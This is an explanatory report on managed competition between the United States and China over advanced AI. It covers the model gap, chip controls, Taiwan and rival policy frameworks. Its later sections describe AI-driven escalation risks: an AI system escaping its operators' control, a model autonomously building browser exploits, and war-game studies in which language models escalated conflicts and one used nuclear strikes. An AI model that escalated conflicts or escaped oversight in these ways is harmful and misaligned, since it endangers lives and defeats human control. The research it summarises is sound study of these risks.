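# Managed Competition Between the United States and China over Advanced AI

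## Background: the two countries, the technology and the risk of war

Managed competition is the policy of competing with a rival while agreeing to limited measures that lower the risk of war. Diplomats and scholars now use the phrase mostly for the United States and China, the world's two largest economies. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and their ships and aircraft operate close to each other in the western Pacific. In the 2020s the two governments have also begun to compete over advanced artificial intelligence, which each regards as a source of economic and military strength. They have also begun to talk to each other about its dangers.

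### Frontier models and computing power

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. The leading ones in late 2026 are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text and other data to write, reason and code. They can work through long tasks with little supervision. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is one of them, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is nearly as capable.

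The clearest reason defence ministries care about such models is that they can find and exploit software flaws. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which researchers had GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, attack the Firefox web browser. Without human help, the model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each.

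Developers train a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. More computation generally produces a better model, and companies need still more to serve customers or run thousands of copies at once. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so companies buy specialised AI chips, the best of them from the American designer Nvidia, and connect hundreds of thousands in data centres.

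A developer without advanced chips will struggle to train a frontier model. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that this is the logic of American export controls on chips. Of the AI computing power that companies have installed worldwide since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, Bogaart and colleagues report. New capacity doubles every nine months, so the absolute gap between the two countries can grow even if China's share holds steady.

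### Two national strategies

The American approach relies on rich private companies building the most capable models they can. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Most of the top American models are closed, meaning customers pay to use them on the company's servers and never receive the weights.

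According to Chan, Chinese policymakers are less interested in artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at any intellectual task) than in spreading AI through factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. A national programme called "AI Plus" serves that purpose. Robots are very important to the programme because China already makes the batteries, sensors and motors that go into them. The Chinese company Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

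Chinese developers have less computing power and less capital, so they work harder at efficiency. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model switches on for each piece of text, and they store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. They also use distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies have accused several Chinese laboratories of secretly distilling their models on a large scale. Chan takes the accusations seriously but argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and points to original methods that Chinese researchers have published and American researchers have recognised.

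Estimates from the research group Epoch AI illustrate how much efficiency can reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many, and scored 145 to Grok's 147 on Epoch's index of general capability. The comparison somewhat overstates Moonshot's efficiency. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and xAI used an unusually large amount of computing power. OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150, took only about sixteen times as many operations as Kimi, according to another speculative estimate. Moonshot also had four more months to learn from other developers' methods.

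Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, alter it and run it for free. This has won them users abroad. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Chan notes that Airbnb's customer-service system relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

Beijing is also trying to build a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, up from a period before 2023 when Nvidia held 90% or more. The bottleneck is manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese factories cannot buy them, so they make repeated passes with older equipment. This produces more faulty chips and raises the cost of each working one. China has the advantage in electricity.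 It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American companies complain that they cannot get enough power for their data centres.

Some Chinese companies are plainly competing with American ones at the frontier, whatever the state's plans emphasize. Chan was describing policy, and conceded that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about general intelligence. Three months after that testimony, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world for model intelligence, according to the Associated Press (2026).

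### How large the gap is

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model with public weights was 93 days behind the American frontier. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that is suited to comparing models of different dates. The first publicly released closed model to score that high, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. By December the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points.

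A lag of this kind grows by one day every day until the next Chinese release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November and had grown to 93 by 3 December. Raschka also left out Chinese models with closed weights, any of which might have a smaller lag. But American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is wider.

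Other measurements from 2026 give longer gaps. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about six months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. CAISI tests each model on tasks in mathematics, science, software and hacking, then estimates a single ability score from the results, adjusting for each task's difficulty. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

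Chinese and American news reports often state the gap as a percentage, which makes it look very small. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3% in October. The percentage depends heavily on the choice of test, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show. The two models were four points apart on a public set of graduate-level science questions, where every strong model now scores above 90%. On a private test, in which the model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, more easily than to one they have never seen.

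CAISI is part of the US government and China Daily belongs to the Chinese government, and each one's figure favors its own country. Epoch AI, which belongs to neither government, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Raschka's figure of three months suggests that the gap has narrowed since, but it comes from a different scale. Repeated measurements by one body are better evidence, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made some for hacking ability. AISI put the best downloadable model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests of such models. The gap in hacking ability did not narrow further in the autumn. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor six to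 seven months behind, though again on a different scale.

The evidence best supports an American lead of roughly three to eight months, with the latest general measurement at the short end. The gap also changes quickly. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, second to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Seventeen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and widened the gap again. Neither government can be sure what the ranking will be a year from now.

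### Deterrence, escalation and crisis stability

Strategists developed most of the vocabulary for thinking about war between such rivals during the Cold War.

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by convincing its leaders that they would lose more than they gained. The United States, for example, keeps nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea so that no surprise attack could destroy its ability to retaliate.

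Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. In 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and within about a week Germany, Russia, France and Britain were fighting too.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. The Middle East lacked it in June 1967, when Egypt's aircraft stood exposed on their runways and Israel destroyed most of them in a morning by attacking first.

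A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification or an exchange of information, that reduces misperception without limiting weapons. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice before test launches of their long-range missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack.

Strong deterrence does not guarantee crisis stability. Two countries may each have forces powerful enough to make war a terrible prospect, but if those forces are easy to destroy on the ground, each country will have a reason to strike first once war seems likely. Confidence-building measures help reduce the misunderstandings that bring countries to that point, though they do not stop a government that has decided to attack.

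### Taiwan

Taiwan is an island democracy of about 23 million people, some 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the narrowest point. The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan but claims it as part of its territory, and a 2005 Chinese law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if Beijing judges that peaceful unification has become impossible. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and has deliberately not said whether it would fight to defend the island. The United States and China have other disputes that could turn violent, especially in the South China Sea, where Washington has a defence treaty with the Philippines. But Taiwan is the only dispute for which Beijing has written the conditions for using force into law, and both militaries prepare mainly for a war over the island. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that China's leader, Xi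 Jinping, had ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade.

Crisis stability is weak in the western Pacific. American aircraft there depend on a small number of bases, many within range of Chinese missiles, and the missile launchers are targets for American forces. In a severe crisis, commanders on both sides could see an advantage in striking first.

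Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Nvidia and most other AI chip designers don't have their own factories to make them and rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has spent decades refining a process that competitors have found very hard to copy. TSMC also manufactures in Arizona, but it keeps most of its capacity in Taiwan and introduces each new process there first. A war or a long blockade would therefore cut off the hardware that American AI companies depend on. An invader could not count on keeping the factories running, because they need a steady supply of foreign machines, parts and chemicals, as well as engineers willing to work there.

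### Leaders' meetings, 2023–2026

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping.
- 16 November 2024, Lima, Peru: Biden and Xi, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.
- 30 October 2025, Busan, South Korea: President Donald Trump and Xi, their first meeting of Trump's second term.
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi, on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, as CSIS noted.
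- September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi at the White House, the second of the year's meetings in CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026).
- November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi, at the APEC summit.
- Mid-December 2026, Miami: a further Trump–Xi meeting, likely but still to come, at the G20 summit of major economies.

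## What managed competition means, and how it differs from containment and a grand bargain

A government that practises managed competition expects its rivalry to last and does not plan for a final victory. It keeps seeking advantage in trade, technology, arms and diplomacy, and assumes that the other side will too. But it treats a few acts as too dangerous for either side to commit, and it keeps communication channels open to the other government for emergencies such as a collision between two warships.

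Officials call these limits and lines guardrails. A guardrail is any rule, pledge, procedure or telephone link meant to stop competition from turning into armed conflict. Under managed competition in AI, American and Chinese companies could race to build the best model, and Washington could withhold chips. The two governments might still promise each other that only a person could decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

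### Origins of the idea

From the 1970s until the late 2010s, American presidents mostly pursued engagement, which meant trading and talking with China in the hope that it would become more open and cooperative. As that policy lost support, Campbell and Sullivan (2019), who had both served in the Obama administration, proposed a replacement in *Competition Without Catastrophe*. They argued that engagement had failed because it assumed Washington could change China's political system, and that the newer supporters of confrontation assumed the same thing but would use pressure instead of trade. They wanted Americans to accept competition as "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved".

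They wanted the United States to deter Chinese attacks without trying to regain military dominance in the western Pacific. That meant spending less on expensive ships such as aircraft carriers and more on drones, submarines and fast missiles. In every military field, they wanted rules at least as detailed as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave American and Soviet crews procedures for avoiding dangerous misunderstandings. They would restrict trade only in technologies critical to national security or human rights. On Taiwan, they hoped for no more than a tacit understanding that neither side would change the status quo on its own.

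AI was a minor topic in the essay, one of several fields in which Campbell and Sullivan urged more public investment. But in *The Tech High Ground* (2026), Sullivan called technology "the central front" of the rivalry.

Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, made a more ambitious proposal in *Short of War* (2021). The United States could largely follow Campbell and Sullivan's strategy alone, whereas Rudd wanted the two governments to negotiate a joint framework, which he called "managed strategic competition". It would set hard limits on each country's security conduct but allow open competition in diplomacy, economics and ideology, with cooperation where interests overlapped. He modeled it on the procedures that Washington and Moscow built after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to nuclear war.

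Rudd put the case to Chinese officials in a speech, *Managed Strategic Competition* (2021), at a forum of China's foreign ministry. He suggested that Washington keep to its "One China" policy, under which it has official relations with Beijing and not with Taipei, and that Beijing cut back its military exercises in the Taiwan Strait. He also said the two countries needed to cooperate on several subjects, including limits on AI warfare as part of nuclear arms control.

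Under the framework in Rudd's book *The Avoidable War* (2022), each president would give a senior official responsibility for the whole relationship. These officials would agree on procedures for handling red lines such as Taiwan. They would also list the fields in which both sides accepted full competition, and Rudd gives semiconductors as an example. Presumably China would then have to tolerate American efforts to stay ahead in chips, and the United States would have to tolerate Chinese efforts to catch up.

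Rudd did not expect the two governments to trust each other. Each would monitor the other with its existing intelligence systems, and if one seemed to have crossed a red line, senior officials would talk before either side escalated. He admitted that this could not stop a planned surprise attack. It would mostly help with accidents at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. This kind of monitoring also works better for ships than for AI, because a model's capabilities aren't visible in satellite photographs.

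*Short of Disaster* (2021), from the website China-US Focus, criticized Rudd for seeming ready to count anything short of war as a win. That is fair, but his framework would still require a lot from both governments. Neither has shown much willingness to negotiate new written limits on its actions around Taiwan.

### The Biden administration's version

Sullivan became Biden's national security adviser and Campbell his chief White House official for Asia, so they were unusually well placed to turn their essay's ideas into policy. Rudd observed in *Rivals Within Reason?* (2022) that Biden had largely kept Trump's tough measures against China while the US and Chinese governments worked tentatively towards some stabilising arrangements.

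Rush Doshi, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, describes how the administration practiced managed competition in *What Does America Want From China?* (Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, 2024). It began by cutting back high-level meetings. It spent its first years on domestic investment and alliances, including a security pact with Australia and Britain, and stepped up diplomacy with Beijing only when it believed its position was stronger. After Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, the two militaries resumed some contacts.

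The administration kept adding competitive measures during the same period. It tightened controls on chip exports, began screening American investment in China and barred transfers of Americans' personal data. Doshi sees no contradiction, because face-to-face talks let officials explain each measure's purpose and limits so that Beijing would not assume the worst. He calls this "tactical reassurance" and distinguishes it from a deeper kind that would resolve the two countries' basic disagreements, which he thought unlikely.

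This was closer to Campbell and Sullivan's strategy than to Rudd's. Washington and Beijing restored some communication channels, but they never negotiated a joint list of red lines or agreed on areas where each would accept anything the other did short of using force.

### Containment and the grand bargain

Containment is a policy of denying a rival further power, sometimes in the hope that its system will weaken or change. The American diplomat George Kennan devised it in the 1940s against the Soviet Union, which he expected to decay from within. Campbell and Sullivan doubted that it would work against China. They wrote that no other American adversary of the past century had reached 60% of US economic output, a mark China passed in 2014. China was also the largest trading partner of more than two-thirds of the world's countries, few of which would want to help isolate it. They also did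 not think a prudent strategy could depend on the Communist Party's collapse, because the party had adapted so often.

A grand bargain is a single negotiated settlement in which each side makes large concessions on the main issues in dispute. The political scientist Charles Glaser proposed the best-known version in *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015). The United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan, and in return China would peacefully settle its disputes in the South China and East China Seas and officially accept a long-term American military role in East Asia.

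Glaser drew on bargaining theories, which hold that war becomes more likely when a country's power outgrows what it gets from existing arrangements. China was rising quickly, and Taiwan was the one dispute that seemed serious enough to cause a war with the United States. Yet Glaser considered Taiwan a secondary American interest. He argued that conceding on Taiwan would remove the most likely cause of war and a deep source of Chinese suspicion, and would reduce the need for the two navies to compete for control of the surrounding sea lanes.

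China's concessions would protect the United States against the obvious danger that Beijing would take Taiwan and then demand more. A government that meant to drive American forces out of Asia would be unlikely to give up maritime claims and accept those forces' presence, so if Beijing agreed to the terms, Washington would have some evidence that China's aims were limited.

Glaser called the choice between his bargain and the alternatives "a close call". His shorter policy brief, *Time for a U.S.-China Grand Bargain* (2015), concedes that Taiwan's people would probably lose some of their political institutions and freedoms if Beijing gained control. He also recognised that American allies might doubt Washington's promises to them, though he expected them to stay because they had no better protector. Moving towards the bargain in stages could be dangerous too. If Washington hinted that its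 commitment to Taiwan would end, Taiwan might declare independence while it still expected American help, just as Beijing began to doubt that help would come.

Campbell and Sullivan thought the bargain could not be enforced, because the American concessions would be hard to reverse, while a stronger China could break its promises later. The Diplomat (2015), a magazine on Asian affairs, doubted that American concessions would transform China's behaviour, and thought such proposals had been more plausible before about 2008.

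AI has since made the terms of a grand bargain worse for the United States. American AI companies depend on Taiwan's chip factories, which makes it harder to call the island a secondary interest but also gives Washington a reason to want some settlement. Some AI researchers favour a grand bargain limited to AI, in the form of a comprehensive treaty.

| | Managed competition | Containment | Grand bargain |
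|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Coexist on favourable terms and avoid war | Stop the rival from gaining power, and perhaps outlast its system | Settle the main disputes so that the rivalry eases |
| **Concessions** | Each side gives up a few dangerous acts | As few as possible | Large and hard to reverse. In Glaser's plan, Washington gives up its commitment to Taiwan, and Beijing settles its maritime disputes and accepts American forces in Asia |
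| **Instruments** | Deterrence, alliances, selective trade restrictions, crisis channels, codes of conduct | Military build-up, alliances, broad denial of trade and technology | A negotiated settlement, with enough military strength to deter cheating |
| **View of the rival's government** | Likely to endure, so others must deal with it as it is | The main source of the trouble, and possibly brittle | Limited enough in its aims for a deal to satisfy it |
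| **What counts as failure** | War, or a steady loss of position | The rival keeps growing stronger | The rival accepts the concession and demands another |

Managed competition, containment and a grand bargain all include deterrence and alliances, and an export control can serve either managed competition or containment. Observers therefore can't tell from the measure alone which policy a government is following. A ban on selling certain chips might be a narrow precaution against their military use or part of a campaign to keep a whole country poor.

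### The argument for winning

Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher's *No Substitute for Victory* (2024) argued that the United States should win the competition and stop trying to manage it. Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Gallagher had led the House committee on China. They credited Biden with strengthening alliances and restricting technology, but thought he was wasting these gains on a short-term thaw in relations. Meanwhile, China had more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and was supporting Russia, Iran and North Korea.

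According to quotations in the ChinaTalk newsletter's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, they defined winning as a change in what China's rulers and people want. The rulers would give up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and the Chinese people would look for models of government that did not depend on repression. Doshi noted that they also wrote of a China "free from communist dictatorship". They denied calling for forcible regime change.

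Pottinger and Gallagher disagreed with Biden's officials mainly about how the Communist Party behaves under pressure. In their reply to critics, they argued that communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they grow more comfortable. They cited the 1970s, when Washington pursued détente, a relaxation of tensions with Moscow, and Soviet aggression increased. It abated only after presidents Carter and Reagan took a harder line. If they are right, guardrails can do harm, because a calmer relationship gives Beijing time to repair its economy. In *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024), written for The Washington Post, they complained that a critic had described the risks of countering China without assessing the harm of failing to act.

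Doshi replied that they were betting on the collapse or liberalisation of a great power. Even if the Communist Party fell, its successor might be no gentler, as Russia under Vladimir Putin had shown. A leadership that believed Washington wanted it gone would also have little reason to restrain itself. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours military restraint, made the same point, and added that Washington should promise to moderate its own behaviour if China did so.

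Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg, two former State Department officials, replied that outside pressure tends to strengthen authoritarian governments by feeding nationalism. They compared the proposal to "rollback", the 1950s American idea of pushing back Soviet power, which they blamed for bringing the superpowers close to nuclear war. Paul Heer, formerly the American intelligence community's senior analyst for East Asia, thought Pottinger and Gallagher had exaggerated China's ambitions. In his view, Beijing wants as much power and wealth as it can get but considers global domination too costly and probably impossible.

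The Soviet precedent can't settle this. ChinaTalk pointed out that Reagan's confrontation with Moscow led to a serious nuclear scare in 1983 and ended peacefully only because Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to let much of the Soviet system go. Xi has spoken of that episode with contempt. ChinaTalk's other example was Japan, whose leaders fell into a "dark spiral" before attacking Pearl Harbor. Pottinger and Gallagher are right that the Soviet economy was larger than people remember, at 57% of American output by one CIA estimate from the 1970s. But the Soviet Union traded little with the West, and they concede that reducing dependence on China will be much harder.

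Pottinger and Gallagher's better argument is about enforcement. In March 2022 Biden warned Xi not to give material support to Russia's war in Ukraine. Xi gave it anyway, they wrote, and faced almost no consequences. A government that doesn't enforce its warnings will find it hard to make a rival respect any limit, including a guardrail. Most supporters of managed competition would agree, and Doshi welcomed several of the pair's military proposals, including a fund of $20 billion a year for deterrence in Asia. He objected to making victory the declared goal, and he had the stronger case, because the United States can build up its forces in the Pacific without telling China's leaders that it looks forward to the end of their rule.

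### Whether one side can win the AI contest

Managing a rivalry makes less sense if one side can soon win it outright, and many Americans think AI could make that possible. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race "to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Lawfare).

Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, sets out the reasoning before criticising it. Britain's early lead in steam engines and mechanical looms made it rich, and British law, language and institutions then spread around the world. A country that made a comparable breakthrough in AI might pull ahead of its rivals in the same way. In the most dramatic version, a "takeoff", an AI system becomes better and faster at improving itself than people are, and a small early lead becomes enormous. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that many leaders of frontier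 laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably as they grow. If they are right, superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive within three to five years.

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's senior policy official under Biden, expects a long contest between two AI powers, each ahead in different areas. He argues that American companies lead in the most capable models and computing power, while Chinese companies could lead in selling cheaper models abroad and in building AI into factories, vehicles and other machines. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl thought Trump's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers made this split in leadership more likely. Kahl and Mitre's earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated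 Than You Think* counted at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to spread it through the economy.

If Kahl is right, the United States needs something like managed competition. He recommends preparing for a long contest while engaging China on the dangers that advanced AI poses to both countries.

The record so far supports him. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier despite having much less computing power. Drexel also doubts that either country will gain a lasting decisive lead, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute applies the same lesson to superintelligence, arguing that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind unless the first country to build it gained a decisive advantage immediately.

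A takeoff could change this. A six-month lag is modest at the speed AI research has moved until now, but if AI systems made research ten times faster, the leader would do five years' worth of work in that time. The country with more chips could also run more of these systems, so the American advantage in computing power would matter more than it does today.

Even a very large lead would be temporary unless the country that held it used it to stop its rival from catching up, perhaps by disabling the rival's data centres or threatening to. Such an attack could start a war, so a government that hoped to win this way would still need a way to keep the peace in the meantime, and its rival would have good reason to be frightened.

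Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that confident strategies for AI depend on unstated guesses about whether breakthroughs build on one another and how easily others can copy them. They recommend a strategy that would hold up under several assumptions. The technology industry also has commercial reasons to sound confident. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies invoking China to argue for lighter regulation and for military partnerships. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of all. None of this rules out a decisive lead, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence than the industry's own forecasts.

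### Chinese objections to "competition" and "guardrails"

Beijing has often rejected the language of managed competition, even while taking part in meetings that American officials describe in those terms. Foreign Minister Qin Gang explained why at a press conference in March 2023, a month after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Qin said that what Washington called competition was really all-round containment and suppression, and he compared the United States to an Olympic runner who keeps trying to trip an opponent. He said that Americans used "guardrails" to mean that China should not respond when the United States attacked it in word or deed. He also warned that no number of guardrails would prevent a crash if the United States kept speeding down the wrong road.

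Some Americans share the first complaint. *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.-China Relations*, from the Quincy Institute in Washington, notes that "competition" can mean anything from a game of chess to a global war. Americans associate the word with sport or rival soft drinks, which lets their leaders present almost any hostile measure as harmless. In his account of the Biden years, for example, Doshi listed the new chip controls and investment restrictions as proof that diplomacy had not made Washington soft. A Chinese official could use the same list to argue that Washington was just as hostile despite the diplomacy.

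China's objection to guardrails is partly about incentives. Campbell and Sullivan reported in 2019 that Chinese leaders feared crisis communication would let the United States act with impunity. In Beijing's view, the danger of an accident is one of the few things that might discourage American ships and aircraft from coming close to China's coast. If the patrols were safer, there might be more of them. This reasoning is coherent but reckless, because it uses the risk of an unwanted war as a deterrent. Chinese pilots and captains have added to that risk by harassing American planes and ships.

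There is also a suspicion that the United States would write AI guardrails to suit itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would build American values into AI practices and then spread them around the world. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets the second remark as expressing an ambition to compete over international norms. The analysis still welcomes talks on AI and considers chip sales the most practical test of each side's sincerity.

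### "De-risking" and "strategic stability"

Bessent has also said that the United States wants to "de-risk" from China, not decouple. De-risking means depending less on a rival for goods that would matter in a crisis, such as rare earths, while leaving most other trade alone. It sounds gentler than containment, and it gives Beijing some assurance that Washington does not want to cut all economic ties. But de-risking is an economic policy that each country can carry out alone. It sets no rules for warships or weapons, so it covers only part of what managed competition requires.

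In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In nuclear arms control, strategic stability has a fairly exact meaning, which is crisis stability with no pressure on either side to build more weapons out of fear. The two leaders used the term much more loosely, to describe the whole relationship. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) describes the phrase as a Chinese attempt to frame the relationship, as much about politics and economics as about military power.

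Xi explained it in four parts, according to the account of the talks from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Cooperation would be the mainstay, competition would stay "within proper limits", differences would be manageable, and both countries could expect peace. So Beijing now uses the word "competition" itself, provided that cooperation comes first and the competition has limits. Xi also called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. The White House fact sheet, which is mostly about trade, does not mention Taiwan.

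Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, concludes that Washington wants "strategic stability" to bring economic calm and purchases it can advertise, while Beijing wants the United States to respect China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, and to stop defining the relationship mainly as strategic competition. Liu distinguishes the arrangement from Biden's competition with guardrails and calls it "managed rivalry through bilateral bargaining". It is also not a grand bargain, because the main causes of the rivalry remain. The new Board of Trade will deal only with "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude advanced chips and AI.

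By the ordinary definition, this is still managed competition, since both governments expect to keep competing and have agreed to keep talking. It is weakest on what each side will refrain from doing, because Xi's "proper limits" have no agreed content and American conservatives want limits of a different kind. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Harding (2026) urged the administration to define stability as the absence of Chinese coercion. He thought the summits had made the relationship less likely to deteriorate, but that it still had little room to improve.

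A pending arms sale to Taiwan, worth more than $14 billion, shows how the two readings conflict. Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip", and a White House review was still holding up the package when Harding wrote in September. Beijing considers arms sales to Taiwan a violation of its core interests, so Xi would see approval as a breach of the stability he had agreed with Trump. Harding wanted the decision to depend on Taiwan's defence needs and American law. If Trump instead gave up the sale in return for a Chinese concession, he would move towards the kind of exchange Glaser proposed, but without settling the other disputes, which was supposed to make that exchange safe.

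## How AI rivalry could lead to armed conflict

A dispute over Taiwan could lead to war even without AI, but competition over AI adds four more dangers. Autonomous vehicles could start fighting before anyone in charge knew about it. Advice from AI systems could make commanders more likely to use force. A government could mistake an AI-enabled cyberattack, or an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, for a deliberate attack by its rival. And a country that feared falling permanently behind in AI could attack while it still had a good chance of winning. Most of these wars would begin with a mistake, but a country that attacked for fear of falling behind might do so with good information and after careful thought.

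### Clashes between autonomous vehicles

A growing share of US and Chinese ships and aircraft in the western Pacific will carry no crew. In 2023 the Pentagon began Replicator, a programme that aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers.

A clash could begin when an American carrier group near Taiwan sends uncrewed boats ahead to keep other vessels away, and Chinese drones fly low to photograph the boats. The software on one boat classifies a fast, descending drone as an attacker and shoots it down. The other drones have instructions to protect one another, so they jam the boats' radios. The boats lose contact with their operators, and their software treats the jamming as further evidence of an attack. Two minutes later there is wreckage in the water, and neither side's officers can say who started it. Every machine has followed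 its rules, but nobody had tested how the two sets of rules would interact, because both are secret.

Financial markets have had an accident of this kind. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% and most of the way back up in little more than half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but two rival navies have no common authority that could halt their automated systems.

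People would still decide whether a skirmish became a war, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect automated warfare to give leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They also expect leaders to face huge streams of AI-generated data, some of it possibly fake. A president who waited for a proper investigation might leave American aircraft exposed on runways in the meantime.

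*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) presented a similar crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. An American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and each team advised the president on how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon's stated accuracy and its crew's level of training varied between teams, but neither had a significant effect on their advice. In the second half of the game the weapon misfired, causing casualties among the militia, and the teams' advice then depended on whether China wanted to escalate. It is sensible to watch the other side's behaviour after an accident, but worrying that the experts paid so little attention beforehand to how likely one was.

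A clash that destroys only machines may be easier to stop than one that kills people. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying it would have killed about 150 people over the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But commanders will take more risks with a drone than with a pilot, so there may be more clashes. Near Taiwan, the drones would operate among crewed ships, so a clash could still kill people.

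### AI advice in a crisis

A staff officer might ask a language model to summarise intelligence, predict an opponent's reaction or draft options for a commander, even though no government proposes to let one run a war. If the options lean towards force, or the summary omits an important doubt, the commander begins with biased advice or incomplete intelligence. A pledge to keep people in control of nuclear weapons would not prevent this, because a person would still make the decision.

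Researchers have used war games to test whether language models tend to escalate or defuse conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first of these experiments. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. A country could send messages and take up to three other actions per turn from a list of 27, which ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers scored the actions for severity, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear strike.

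All five models escalated at the start, even in the scenario with no initial conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." Every model built up its armed forces, although disarmament was an available action and would have brought some benefits.

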